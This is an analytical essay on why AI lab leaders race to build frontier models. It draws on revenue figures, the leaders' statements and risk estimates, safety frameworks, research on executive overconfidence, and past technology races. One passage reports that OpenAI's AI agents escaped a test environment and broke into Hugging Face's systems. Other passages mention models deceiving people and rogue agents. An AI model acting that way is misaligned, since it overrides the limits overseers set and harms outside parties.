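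These commitments will look sensible if revenue keeps multiplying, but *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that the same filing warns growth may slow sharply. Unlike the simulated firms, labs can protect themselves by renting spare computing power to each other, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. This helps much less if demand falls short across the whole industry at once.

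Commitments like these also reduce what a lab would save by slowing down, so hurrying may be a rational response to pressure that an earlier, overconfident decision created.

### Who has led in AI since 2022

OpenAI opened the mass market for chatbots when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Anthropic released competing chatbots to the public in March 2023. If releasing first determined which company won the market, OpenAI should have kept its lead.

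ChatGPT still has the most users, though its lead has shrunk. It had over a billion monthly users in June 2026, but its market share had fallen below half for the first time, according to Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%.

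ChatGPT looks much stronger when measured by how often people use it. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of visits to six chatbots' websites and apps in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's share of visits can exceed its share of users because someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each but accounts for far more visits to ChatGPT. Most people seem to have kept mainly using the chatbot from the company that arrived first.

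Revenue gives the opposite result. Figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) imply that OpenAI was earning roughly six times as much as Anthropic at the start of 2025, when Anthropic's sales were running at $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025, the annual rates were $9 billion for Anthropic and about $21 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's rate was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August. *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's actual sales first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

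OpenAI's early start seems to have given it a lasting advantage with the public, but it didn't secure the most revenue. A few companies still hold most of the market, which fits the idea that the market rewards scale. But the lead in revenue changed hands within four years, and a company that is behind can apparently catch up quickly if customers prefer its models. This makes it harder to defend the belief that a company will lose the market if it falls a few weeks behind.

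Labs still have a reason to hurry when the market leader changes often. If customers move to whichever model is currently best, a lab loses sales every week that its newest model stays in testing. But it can win many of those customers back when it releases the model, so the loss is closer to a few weeks of some customers' spending than to the whole market. A manager could reasonably shorten a test to avoid that loss if the danger were small, but the loss wouldn't justify risks as large as a true winner-take-all race would.

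Lab leaders could reply that they expect to win later, through a feedback loop in which models speed up AI research, and past sales can't rule this out. If that loop were already strong, the leading lab should be pulling steadily away from the others. But OpenAI lost its revenue lead during 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Any such loop was apparently still too weak to lock in a winner, though it could become stronger as models do more of the research.

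## The leaders' own case for staying at the frontier

Market pressure can explain why a lab hurries once it is competing, but not why someone who thought AI might be deadly would start one. Shortly before Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have also warned of disaster and carried on building AI. Between them, the four argue that others would build it anyway, that safety researchers need the strongest models, that a leading company can influence its competitors and the law, and that more people would die if AI were delayed.

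### Why they say they build it

Musk gives the simplest reason. In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superhuman AI, quote these remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. Musk added that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. He had sounded more hopeful when he launched xAI in 2023, arguing that an AI built to be as curious as possible would want to keep people around because they are interesting.

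Amodei argues more broadly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

This argument works better for one lab than for all of them. Each of five labs may be right that its own departure would change little, yet progress might slow a great deal if all five left. Amodei's answer depends on how fast China could advance alone. Even if he is right about that, his answer shows only that staying does little harm, so a leader who says that staying does good needs another argument.

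One argument is that safety research needs strong models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects to need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants powerful AI to defend against rogue AI agents, but warns against making this "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

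Researchers can do much of this work with access to a strong model, without owning it or being the first to build one. But outsiders need the company's permission to use its model, and few could afford to train a frontier model just to study how training goes wrong.

Amodei also has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would eventually prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would lead to 15 million deaths. The delay would be expected to save as many of the 8.3 billion or so people now alive if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.18 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19.82%. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a weak argument against a pause that makes extinction even slightly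 less likely, though they are a good argument against one that achieves nothing.

### Where the four disagree

Altman mostly uses AI's benefits to justify smaller harms. In October 2026 he said that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control from the harms he would accept (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). When Politico asked how his views differed from Anthropic's, he said he saw "a lot of daylight" between them (Slashdot, 2026).

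Altman's other great fear is that one person, company or country will use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. This gives him a reason to make AI widely available. He also favours making models safer by learning from real use, as he explained in an August 2026 interview transcribed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). Amodei worries more about authoritarian governments, and wants democracies to keep a large enough lead to have time to be careful.

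Hassabis is the least comfortable with leaving these choices to companies. According to Pillay, he said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology had "probably too much" responsibility. He has called for international bodies modelled on the International Energy Agency or CERN, the European physics laboratory. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and used it for more scientific problems first.

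### The risks they admit to

Musk and Amodei have put numbers on the danger. Altman declined to give one in July 2026, though he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was above zero, but that any number would imply too much precision.

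| Leader | Chance of catastrophe | When stated | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 20% | February 2025 | Human "annihilation" by AI |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 2023 | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation, including through misuse or conflict |
| Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Altman | Declined to say | July 2026 | AI wiping out humanity |
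| Hassabis | Above zero, no figure | July 2025 | AI catastrophe in general |

Musk's 20% chance that everyone dies is a darker forecast than Amodei's 25% chance that civilisation goes badly wrong, which could happen without everyone dying. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's usual range as 10% to 20%. None of these figures has a time frame, but in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

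Judging whether a company should stay also requires knowing how high the risk would be without it. Suppose four equally strong labs together create a 20% chance of catastrophe. A fifth lab joins, is as likely as any of the others to build the decisive system, and is half as dangerous if it does. The total risk falls to 18%. But if the newcomer makes every lab hurry, and hurrying raises the danger from each by just over a tenth, the total returns to 20%.

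If the other four copy some of the newcomer's practices and become 10% safer, the risk falls to 16.4%. The newcomer's presence then helps unless the extra hurry raises the danger by more than 22%. A careful lab that may not win can therefore do almost as much good through its influence on competitors as through its own care.

### Did other companies copy the careful one?

Amodei calls this influence a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says the leading company has the most influence, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

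The spread of frontier safety frameworks is a good test because the companies published them on known dates. Anthropic published first, and the other four labs followed within 17 months.

| Company | First framework | What it promised at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind the models' abilities |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | To release only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards |
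| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | To put its thresholds and safeguards fully into practice by early 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | To stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk from cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Safeguards for future models, not those already in development |

The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, all five labs joined a pledge to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta and xAI published theirs within days of that meeting. Anthropic developed the idea partly from the work of the outside evaluators now called METR. The other labs probably copied Anthropic's example, and the summits set a deadline for the slower ones. Their frameworks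 varied in strength, and xAI's draft placed no limits on the models it was then building.

A more recent case took less time. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab and check its safety practices. By mid-October six METR staff had employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

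OpenAI had its own reasons to invite outsiders in. That summer its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a White House accord had recommended steps like these. Still, a competitor adopted a similar practice within about two months, which is better evidence for Amodei's theory than the frameworks that followed a summit.

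The record on shaping law is mixed. Anthropic supported and helped craft California's law on safety frameworks and a similar one in New York. But a company can also use its position to resist regulation. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

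Better evidence would be a burdensome practice that one company started before any government asked for it and that competitors then adopted in a similarly strict form. If Amodei is right about hiring, the labs that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should be the quickest to copy its practices. A fair test would also measure harm by checking whether competitors moved up their own launches in response to Anthropic's models. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the claim that the field is safer with Anthropic in it remains plausible but unproven.

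### They cannot all be the one that should lead

Several labs began because their founders distrusted an existing one. Musk fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether human extinction would be acceptable if it brought smarter machines, and then helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk also turned against OpenAI and then founded xAI. At most one of these founders can be right if each believes that his own company should lead.

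Research on how people judge their own morality suggests that most founders would think this whether or not it was true. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay (2017) asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and ability. Virtually everyone overrated their own morality, even after Tappin and McKay accounted for people knowing less about others than about themselves. People overrated their morality more than their sociability or ability.

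People also overestimate how well they will behave. Before a charity daffodil sale, 83% of the students surveyed in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) expected to buy a flower. On average, the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, but only 43% of the students did. They predicted other people's behaviour better than their own, so a founder might better predict how his lab will act under pressure by asking what he expects of his competitors.

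Feeling morally superior doesn't seem to make people behave better, either. In two later studies with 1,652 people, Tappin and McKay (2019) found that those who felt more superior were no fairer and no more trustworthy in games played for money. The participants were not company heads, and they were judging themselves rather than an organisation. Still, a founder's sincere belief in his own good intentions is weak evidence that his lab will be safer.

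Leaders have two good replies. The first is that one leader may in fact run the safest lab, since a convenient belief can still be true. The second is that leaders may be claiming only that their own company makes the field safer than it would be without it. That could be true of all five companies, even though they can't all deserve to lead. Amodei's theory depends on this second, more modest claim.

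A founder's claim to be careful is weak evidence if most careless founders would say the same. Suppose one lab in five is exceptionally careful. If all the careful labs and 90% of the others call themselves careful, hearing a lab say so raises the chance that it is careful only from 20% to 22%. If half of the careful labs but only a tenth of the others would give up a large sale for safety, seeing a lab do so raises the chance from 20% to 56%. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and those decisions are better evidence than his essays.

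In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, no matter who leads it.

### Critics who doubt the explanations, and insiders who left

Other critics think the leaders' stated reasons don't capture their actual thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people in the labs reason that the race will happen anyway, but consider this too neat to be the main explanation. They suspect that people in the field have grown used to extreme risk. They point out that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while Amodei can calmly discuss a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. They also think that many AI builders fall in love with a hopeful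 idea for making AI safe, and that some don't feel that the danger is real even when they can recite the arguments for it.

They also doubt the argument about China, because OpenAI's founders didn't give it at the start and because people who truly feared a race with China would at least propose a treaty. The second point became weaker in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman both called for cooperation with China. Their guesses about what builders really feel are hard to test, and apply equally to a leader whose argument is right.

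Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, finds a contradiction in the leaders' optimism. She told Pillay that they expect AI to be brilliant enough to find solutions nobody has thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the controls people design for it. Helen Toner sees a "disconnect" between their idealistic public statements and the business logic behind their decisions.

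Some lab employees came to distrust the case for staying. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it neared AGI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

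Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes Coxon's choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" from an institution and "voice" within it. People who stay keep their access and influence, while those who leave can speak freely. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but chose to stay. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI and is not clearly on track to find one.

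## How to tell bias from incentive in a leader's record

When a lab cuts a safety test short, outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the leader was overconfident, wanted to beat a rival or was sensibly protecting revenue. Asking the leader may not help. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* points out that overconfident executives might want to appear prudent in a survey, while a cautious one might feel upbeat that day. Economists have therefore tried to infer confidence from what executives do with their own money and from how executives and the press talk.

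### Options held too long

The best-known measure uses stock options, which let a chief executive buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day the company granted the options. If the share price rises from $50 to $100, the executive can exercise an option, sell the share at once and keep $50. Most options last ten years, and executives can usually exercise them after four.

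Chief executives depend on their company for their pay and much of their wealth, and they can't legally sell their stock options or bet against the company's shares. Unlike an ordinary investor, who can wait for a higher price, a risk-averse executive should therefore cash in the options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classified executives as overconfident if they ever held an option into its last year even though the share price was at least 40% above the option's exercise price.

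Malmendier and Tate applied this test to data on 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. Executives who held options too long made at least one acquisition in 16% of the years studied, compared with 11% for the others. In the three days around a deal's announcement, their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market, against 0.12% for other buyers. Malmendier and Tate concluded that these executives overrated what they could achieve with the companies they bought.

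Private good news about the company doesn't seem to explain why these executives held their options, because on average they would have done at least as well by exercising up to five years earlier and buying a stock index fund. The pattern also doesn't fit executives who knowingly waste shareholders' money to expand the company, since they should want less of their own wealth in it. A taste for risk is harder to rule out, though it would not by itself explain why investors disliked these executives' deals.

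*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared the measure with a consulting firm's assessments of 67 chief executives, based on four-hour interviews. Nine of the 67 had held options too long, and the interviewers had rated them lower for listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability. This fits overconfidence, but an executive who is bad at deciding when to exercise an option may also be bad at judging a takeover. The measure still predicted some investment behaviour after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for ability, but nine people is a very small sample. They also note that executives may hold options because waiting postpones tax or because some boards forbid them to exercise.

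The measure is of little use for the heads of AI labs. Altman has no equity in OpenAI, and Anthropic listed its shares too recently to provide a record. Musk and Zuckerberg might hold their shares to keep their voting power, regardless of what they think the shares are worth.

### Press coverage and speech

Malmendier and Tate also counted articles in five business publications that called an executive confident or optimistic, and compared them with articles that used words such as cautious, practical or frugal. They ignored anything published after an executive's first acquisition, because the deal might have changed the coverage. Executives whom the press had more often called confident had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition at any given time.

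Counting words is a crude method. One article counted towards the optimism of Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video-rental chain Blockbuster, because an analyst thought a forecast about video recorders was optimistic. In 55% of the articles in the confident group, the executives were describing themselves, so the measure partly captures how they chose to appear. The word count also hardly agreed with the options measure, with a correlation of only 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

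Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) found in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* that founders running large American companies used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors than hired chief executives did. But founders may sound more optimistic because they are better at selling or because their companies have better prospects. Executives' actions can also differ from their words. Devers, McNamara and colleagues found in *Do They Walk the Talk?* that chief executives tended to exercise options and sell shares after announcing acquisitions.

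Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, calculated seven indirect measures of overconfidence for the chief executives of 94 large American firms. Only six of the 21 pairs were significantly correlated. One measure, based on how often letters to shareholders contained personal statements, was unrelated to the others. Another, the value of unexercised options, had a correlation of 0.55 with recent returns, which is unsurprising because options gain value when the share price rises. Scholars whom Hill and colleagues asked to judge the measures found none of the seven sufficient. Two studies of "overconfident" executives may therefore be about quite different people.

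### More acquisitions, but also more inventions

The same measures link confidence to innovation. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) studied 627 chief executives at 290 firms. A firm's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 25 to 35% higher after an overconfident chief executive arrived. The difference was larger in more competitive industries. It was also larger where the chief executive was both chairman and president, which suggests that an executive's confidence matters more when fewer people can overrule it.

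*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found a similar pattern in data from 1993 to 2003. Firms with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and citations, even after adjusting for research spending, but only in innovative industries.

Galasso and Simcoe used Malmendier and Tate's options data, so their results are not an independent check on the measure. Their version also labels as overconfident about half of the executives it can classify, which seems too many for an unusual trait. Executives at successful firms have more valuable options, which was a problem for Hirshleifer and colleagues. When they adjusted for five years of share returns in their *Internet Appendix for “Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?”* (2012), the options result weakened across all industries but held for patents in innovative ones. Their definition of an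 innovative industry is also odd, since furniture qualified in all 11 years and chemicals and pharmaceuticals in only two, but a different definition gave similar results.

*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), a meta-analysis of 199 studies, challenges the belief that overconfidence is bad for firms on average. But patents and profits don't measure the risks a firm imposes on others, so a lab's commercial success doesn't show that its leader judged the danger well.

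### Disasters, outcomes and sales pitches

Case studies can show details that these statistics miss, but it is easy to choose cases that support whatever one already believes. Suppose that of 100 bold leaders, 20 have a disaster and 20 have a triumph, while of 100 cautious leaders, five have a disaster and five have a triumph. Bold leaders would then account for 80% of both the disasters and the triumphs, so someone who studied only the disasters might conclude that boldness is ruinous, while someone who studied only the triumphs might recommend it. Hirshleifer and colleagues make this point about well-known stories of headstrong executives. It is better to choose cases by a rule set in advance, such as including every major model a lab released in a given period, even those that caused no trouble.

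Judging a decision by its outcome causes a similar problem. If each of ten releases carries an independent 2% chance of a serious accident, the chance of having none is 82%. A lab could therefore be careless ten times and still have a clean record, while a careful lab could be unlucky. Malmendier and Tate found signs that outcomes affect how people describe executives. About a fifth of the articles in their confident group called the confidence high or excessive, and many of these followed a big decision that turned out badly. Malmendier and Tate excluded such articles from their main test. A fair judgement of a safety decision depends on what the leader knew or could have found out at the time.

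Public statements are also a poor guide to beliefs, because leaders use them to raise money, recruit and influence law. A lab head who says that powerful AI is two years away may believe it, but investors would also like to hear it. Warnings of danger can attract researchers who care about safety and build support for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

Dated test plans and release records are the best evidence of what a company did, but they rarely show why. Evidence about motives can be ranked roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

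1. Private messages and notes written at the time of the decision, when the writer did not expect outsiders to read them and did not know how things would turn out.
2. Sworn testimony. Lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses often speak years later and may have a stake in the case.
3. Filings to financial regulators. A company can be liable for false statements in them, but lawyers also add routine warnings to protect it.
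4. Interviews, including those with former staff, who may know a great deal but also have grievances or loyalties.
5. Speeches, essays, social media posts and launch announcements.

Even private messages can mislead, because people write them to persuade colleagues, and lawyers choose which ones to show a court. If a leader who isn't driven by rivalry writes one message in 100 that sounds hostile towards a competitor, a lawyer who searches 300 messages has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding a hostile message therefore matters less than whether the hostility appears in messages that discuss a launch date or a safety test, and whether the decision changed afterwards.

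### Where the explanations disagree

The most useful observations are those on which the five explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | Overconfidence | Escalation of commitment | Rivalry | Response to the market | Leaders' own reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do founders act differently from hired managers in the same market? | Yes, they allow too little time for safety | Yes, if they made the original bet | Only if they have a history with a competitor | No | Only if their beliefs differ |
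| Does a personal rival provoke more than an equal threat from a stranger? | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the rival seems less careful |
| Does a leader who is far ahead still cut testing? | Yes | Yes, if a bad result could stop the plan | Less, because the rival is no longer close | Less, because hurrying gains little | No, they use the lead for safety work |
| What follows bad news about safety? | Too small a reaction | Excuses and looser limits | Little change unless the rival gains | Caution if customers or courts would punish the company | Caution, even at a cost |
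| Do leaders accept limits that bind everyone? | Reluctantly, because they trust their own safeguards | Not if the limits would stop the plan | Only if the rival loses at least as much | Yes, if others can't cheat | Yes, even if their company loses its lead |

Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founder-run American firms spent more on research and capital than firms run by successors. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey-based study of Chinese chief executives, attributes founders' greater risk-taking to overconfidence. The gap between founders and hired managers was smaller among executives who also chaired the board, perhaps because that much power makes hired managers overconfident too. But founders tend to run younger companies with more room to grow, so a fair comparison needs companies in the same market. Frontier AI offers few such comparisons, because Google is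 the only one of the five labs whose leader answers to a hired chief executive.

After bad news, it can be hard to tell overconfidence from attachment to a plan. Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020), in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, studied 847 American manufacturers and found that firms with overconfident chief executives changed their risk-taking less after poor results. Close to bankruptcy, however, these firms took more risk than others. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (2023) compares 240 attempts to rescue struggling firms and finds that overconfident chief executives who had led the firm into trouble made recovery harder, while overconfident successors made it easier. If the same holds at AI labs, replacing a leader after a failure could help even if the successor is just as overconfident.

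A leader's support for limits on everyone fits both the market explanation and the leaders' own reasons. To tell them apart, one would need to know what the leader's company would lose under the limits. A leader who only wants relief from competition should prefer rules that preserve the company's lead, while one who sincerely fears disaster should accept rules that would end it. Supporting a proposal that has no chance of passing puts almost nothing at risk, so it is weak evidence of either motive.

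### How much one observation is worth

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a leader responds only to market incentives or that rivalry also plays a part. Say, purely for illustration, that the probability of testing getting shorter after a rival's launch is 0.7 if rivalry plays a part and 0.6 if only incentives do. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so seeing a shorter test should raise the observer's probability that rivalry plays a part from 50% to just 54%.

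Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of reacting more strongly to a personal rival than to an equally threatening stranger if rivalry plays a part, and a 20% chance if only incentives do. Seeing the stronger reaction, which is three times as likely with rivalry, raises the probability that rivalry plays a part from 50% to 75%. Seeing no stronger reaction lowers it to 33%, because that result has a 40% chance with rivalry and an 80% chance without.

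About seven independent cases of shorter testing would be as strong as evidence as one clear case of a stronger reaction to a personal rival. In practice it would take more, because launches by the same leader in the same market are not independent. If journalists write about rushed tests but not unhurried ones, a long list of rushed tests is even weaker evidence.

The ratio of 3 also depends on the two competitors being equally threatening. If the personal rival's company is also the one taking more customers, a leader who cares only about revenue would often react more strongly to it. The probability under incentives alone might then be 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would lower the ratio to 1.2 and make the observation no better as evidence than a shorter test.

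## What happened in the browser, social network and driverless car races

Lawsuits and accident investigations have made public many internal documents from the browser, social network and driverless car races, including messages that founders never expected outsiders to read. Boeing's 737 MAX is a useful comparison because hired managers ran the company, whose founder had died in 1956.

### Browsers: Microsoft and Netscape

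In May 1995 Netscape, a company about a year old, made the most popular web browser, and Microsoft had not yet released one. On May 26 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief executive, sent senior staff a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave". It later surfaced in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, according to The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet Tidal Wave,’ 20 years on* (2015). Gates wrote that Microsoft had to "match and beat" what Netscape offered. He admitted, in passages quoted by The 1995 Blog (2020), that he had come to see the internet as more important in several stages.

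Until then, Gates had backed MSN, an online service that Microsoft was about to launch. Subscribers would reach it through Microsoft's own network instead of the web. Gates turned the company towards the web within months, although escalation of commitment predicts that a founder would defend his original plan.

Microsoft's hurry weakened security. In 1996 it introduced ActiveX, which let a web page run a program on a visitor's computer with the same powers as any other software there. The visitor's main protection was a digital signature that identified the program's author. In February 1997 members of a German hacker group, the Chaos Computer Club, showed on television how an ActiveX program could use a visitor's accounting software to order a bank transfer. Sun Microsystems' Java, which Netscape supported, already had a more cautious design that confined programs from the web to a restricted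 area, although researchers found holes in that too.

Netscape, run by a hired chief executive, Jim Barksdale, also hurried. In September 1995 two Berkeley students worked out how to break the encryption that protected its users' purchases, because the browser generated its secret keys predictably. Netscape fixed the problem and the next month began paying people who reported other flaws.

Microsoft had overtaken Netscape by about the end of 1998, but Gates kept putting features ahead of security for another three years, which suggests that the race was not his only reason for doing so. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the later change in priorities to attacks by malicious programs that spread in 2000 and 2001, such as "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in an article by Microsoft (2022)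 that he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates in December 2001 and gave him a book on the subject, which Gates read within days.

Gates, the founder who had started the race, later made a safety tradeoff. On January 15, 2002, he told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security", according to The Register. About 7,000 programmers stopped development that February for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*.

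Customers' complaints seem to have influenced Gates more than winning did. In September 2001 the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, so poor security had begun to threaten sales. An analyst quoted by Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, was surprised that the company was "only now" hearing complaints that users had been making loudly for some time. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Gates's initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top.

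Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, when it had nearly the whole browser market, and then released no major new version for five years. Gates announced the next version, promising better security, in February 2005, three months after the competing browser Firefox launched. So competition at first led companies to neglect security and later, once customers cared about it, helped to restore it.

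Microsoft still framed competition as a race after Bill Gates stopped running the company. In 2023 Satya Nadella, a hired chief executive, invoked Gates's 1995 memo as Microsoft pushed into AI, according to Fortune (2023).

### Social networks: Facebook's growth and its youngest users

In June 2016 about 1.7 billion people used Facebook every month, and no competing social network came close. That month Andrew Bosworth, one of its vice-presidents, wrote a memo to staff called "The Ugly". According to VentureBeat (2018), he argued for relentless growth even if bullying on Facebook led someone to kill themselves or terrorists used it to organise a deadly attack. He wrote that anything that connected more people was "de facto good", in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, and that this justified growth methods he called questionable.

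When the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had meant to provoke a debate. Zuckerberg said he and most of Facebook's staff had strongly disagreed with it, according to The Next Web (2018). A vice-president's memo is weak evidence of what the chief executive believed, and so is a statement made after a leak. Zuckerberg's decisions are better evidence, and two from spring 2020 are unusually well documented.

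Since 2018, Facebook had favoured posts that it expected to attract comments and reshares, and the company's researchers had warned that this rewarded anger and misinformation. Staff had already removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health, and proposed doing so more widely. According to an employee's notes, which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Zuckerberg would not approve the wider change if it materially reduced the kind of engagement the ranking was meant to increase.

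The other decision was about filters that make people in photos look as if they have had cosmetic surgery. Instagram, which Facebook owns, had suspended them in 2019, and several executives wanted to make the ban permanent. According to a complaint by the state of Massachusetts, Zuckerberg overruled the executives in April 2020. He said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president, objected in writing. The company kept a ban on filters that openly promote cosmetic surgery.

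Zuckerberg may have sincerely doubted the evidence. His colleagues wanted to restrict the filters until someone showed they were safe, while he wanted to allow them unless someone showed they did harm. When evidence is ambiguous, the default largely decides the outcome, and he controlled the company, so his default prevailed.

A 2019 research slide among Haugen's documents reported that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that, for most other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it harmed.

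Later lawsuits revealed more about what Meta (the company's name since October 2021) knew. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites testimony about an internal report that, as early as 2018, described endless scrolling, autoplay and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In a June 2019 test, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek sexual contact with children. In October 2020 an employee wrote that 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors came from a feature that suggested people to connect with. By August 2022 the company estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use.

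The court concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its products to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. These findings are about the company and don't establish which of the documents Zuckerberg read. Meta's expert witnesses argued research had not proved that social media causes mental illness, but the judge found they had considered too little of the evidence.

### How the 2026 trials ended

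In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm to young people, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). PBS reported that he also ordered safeguards, such as a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but only in New Mexico and with no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

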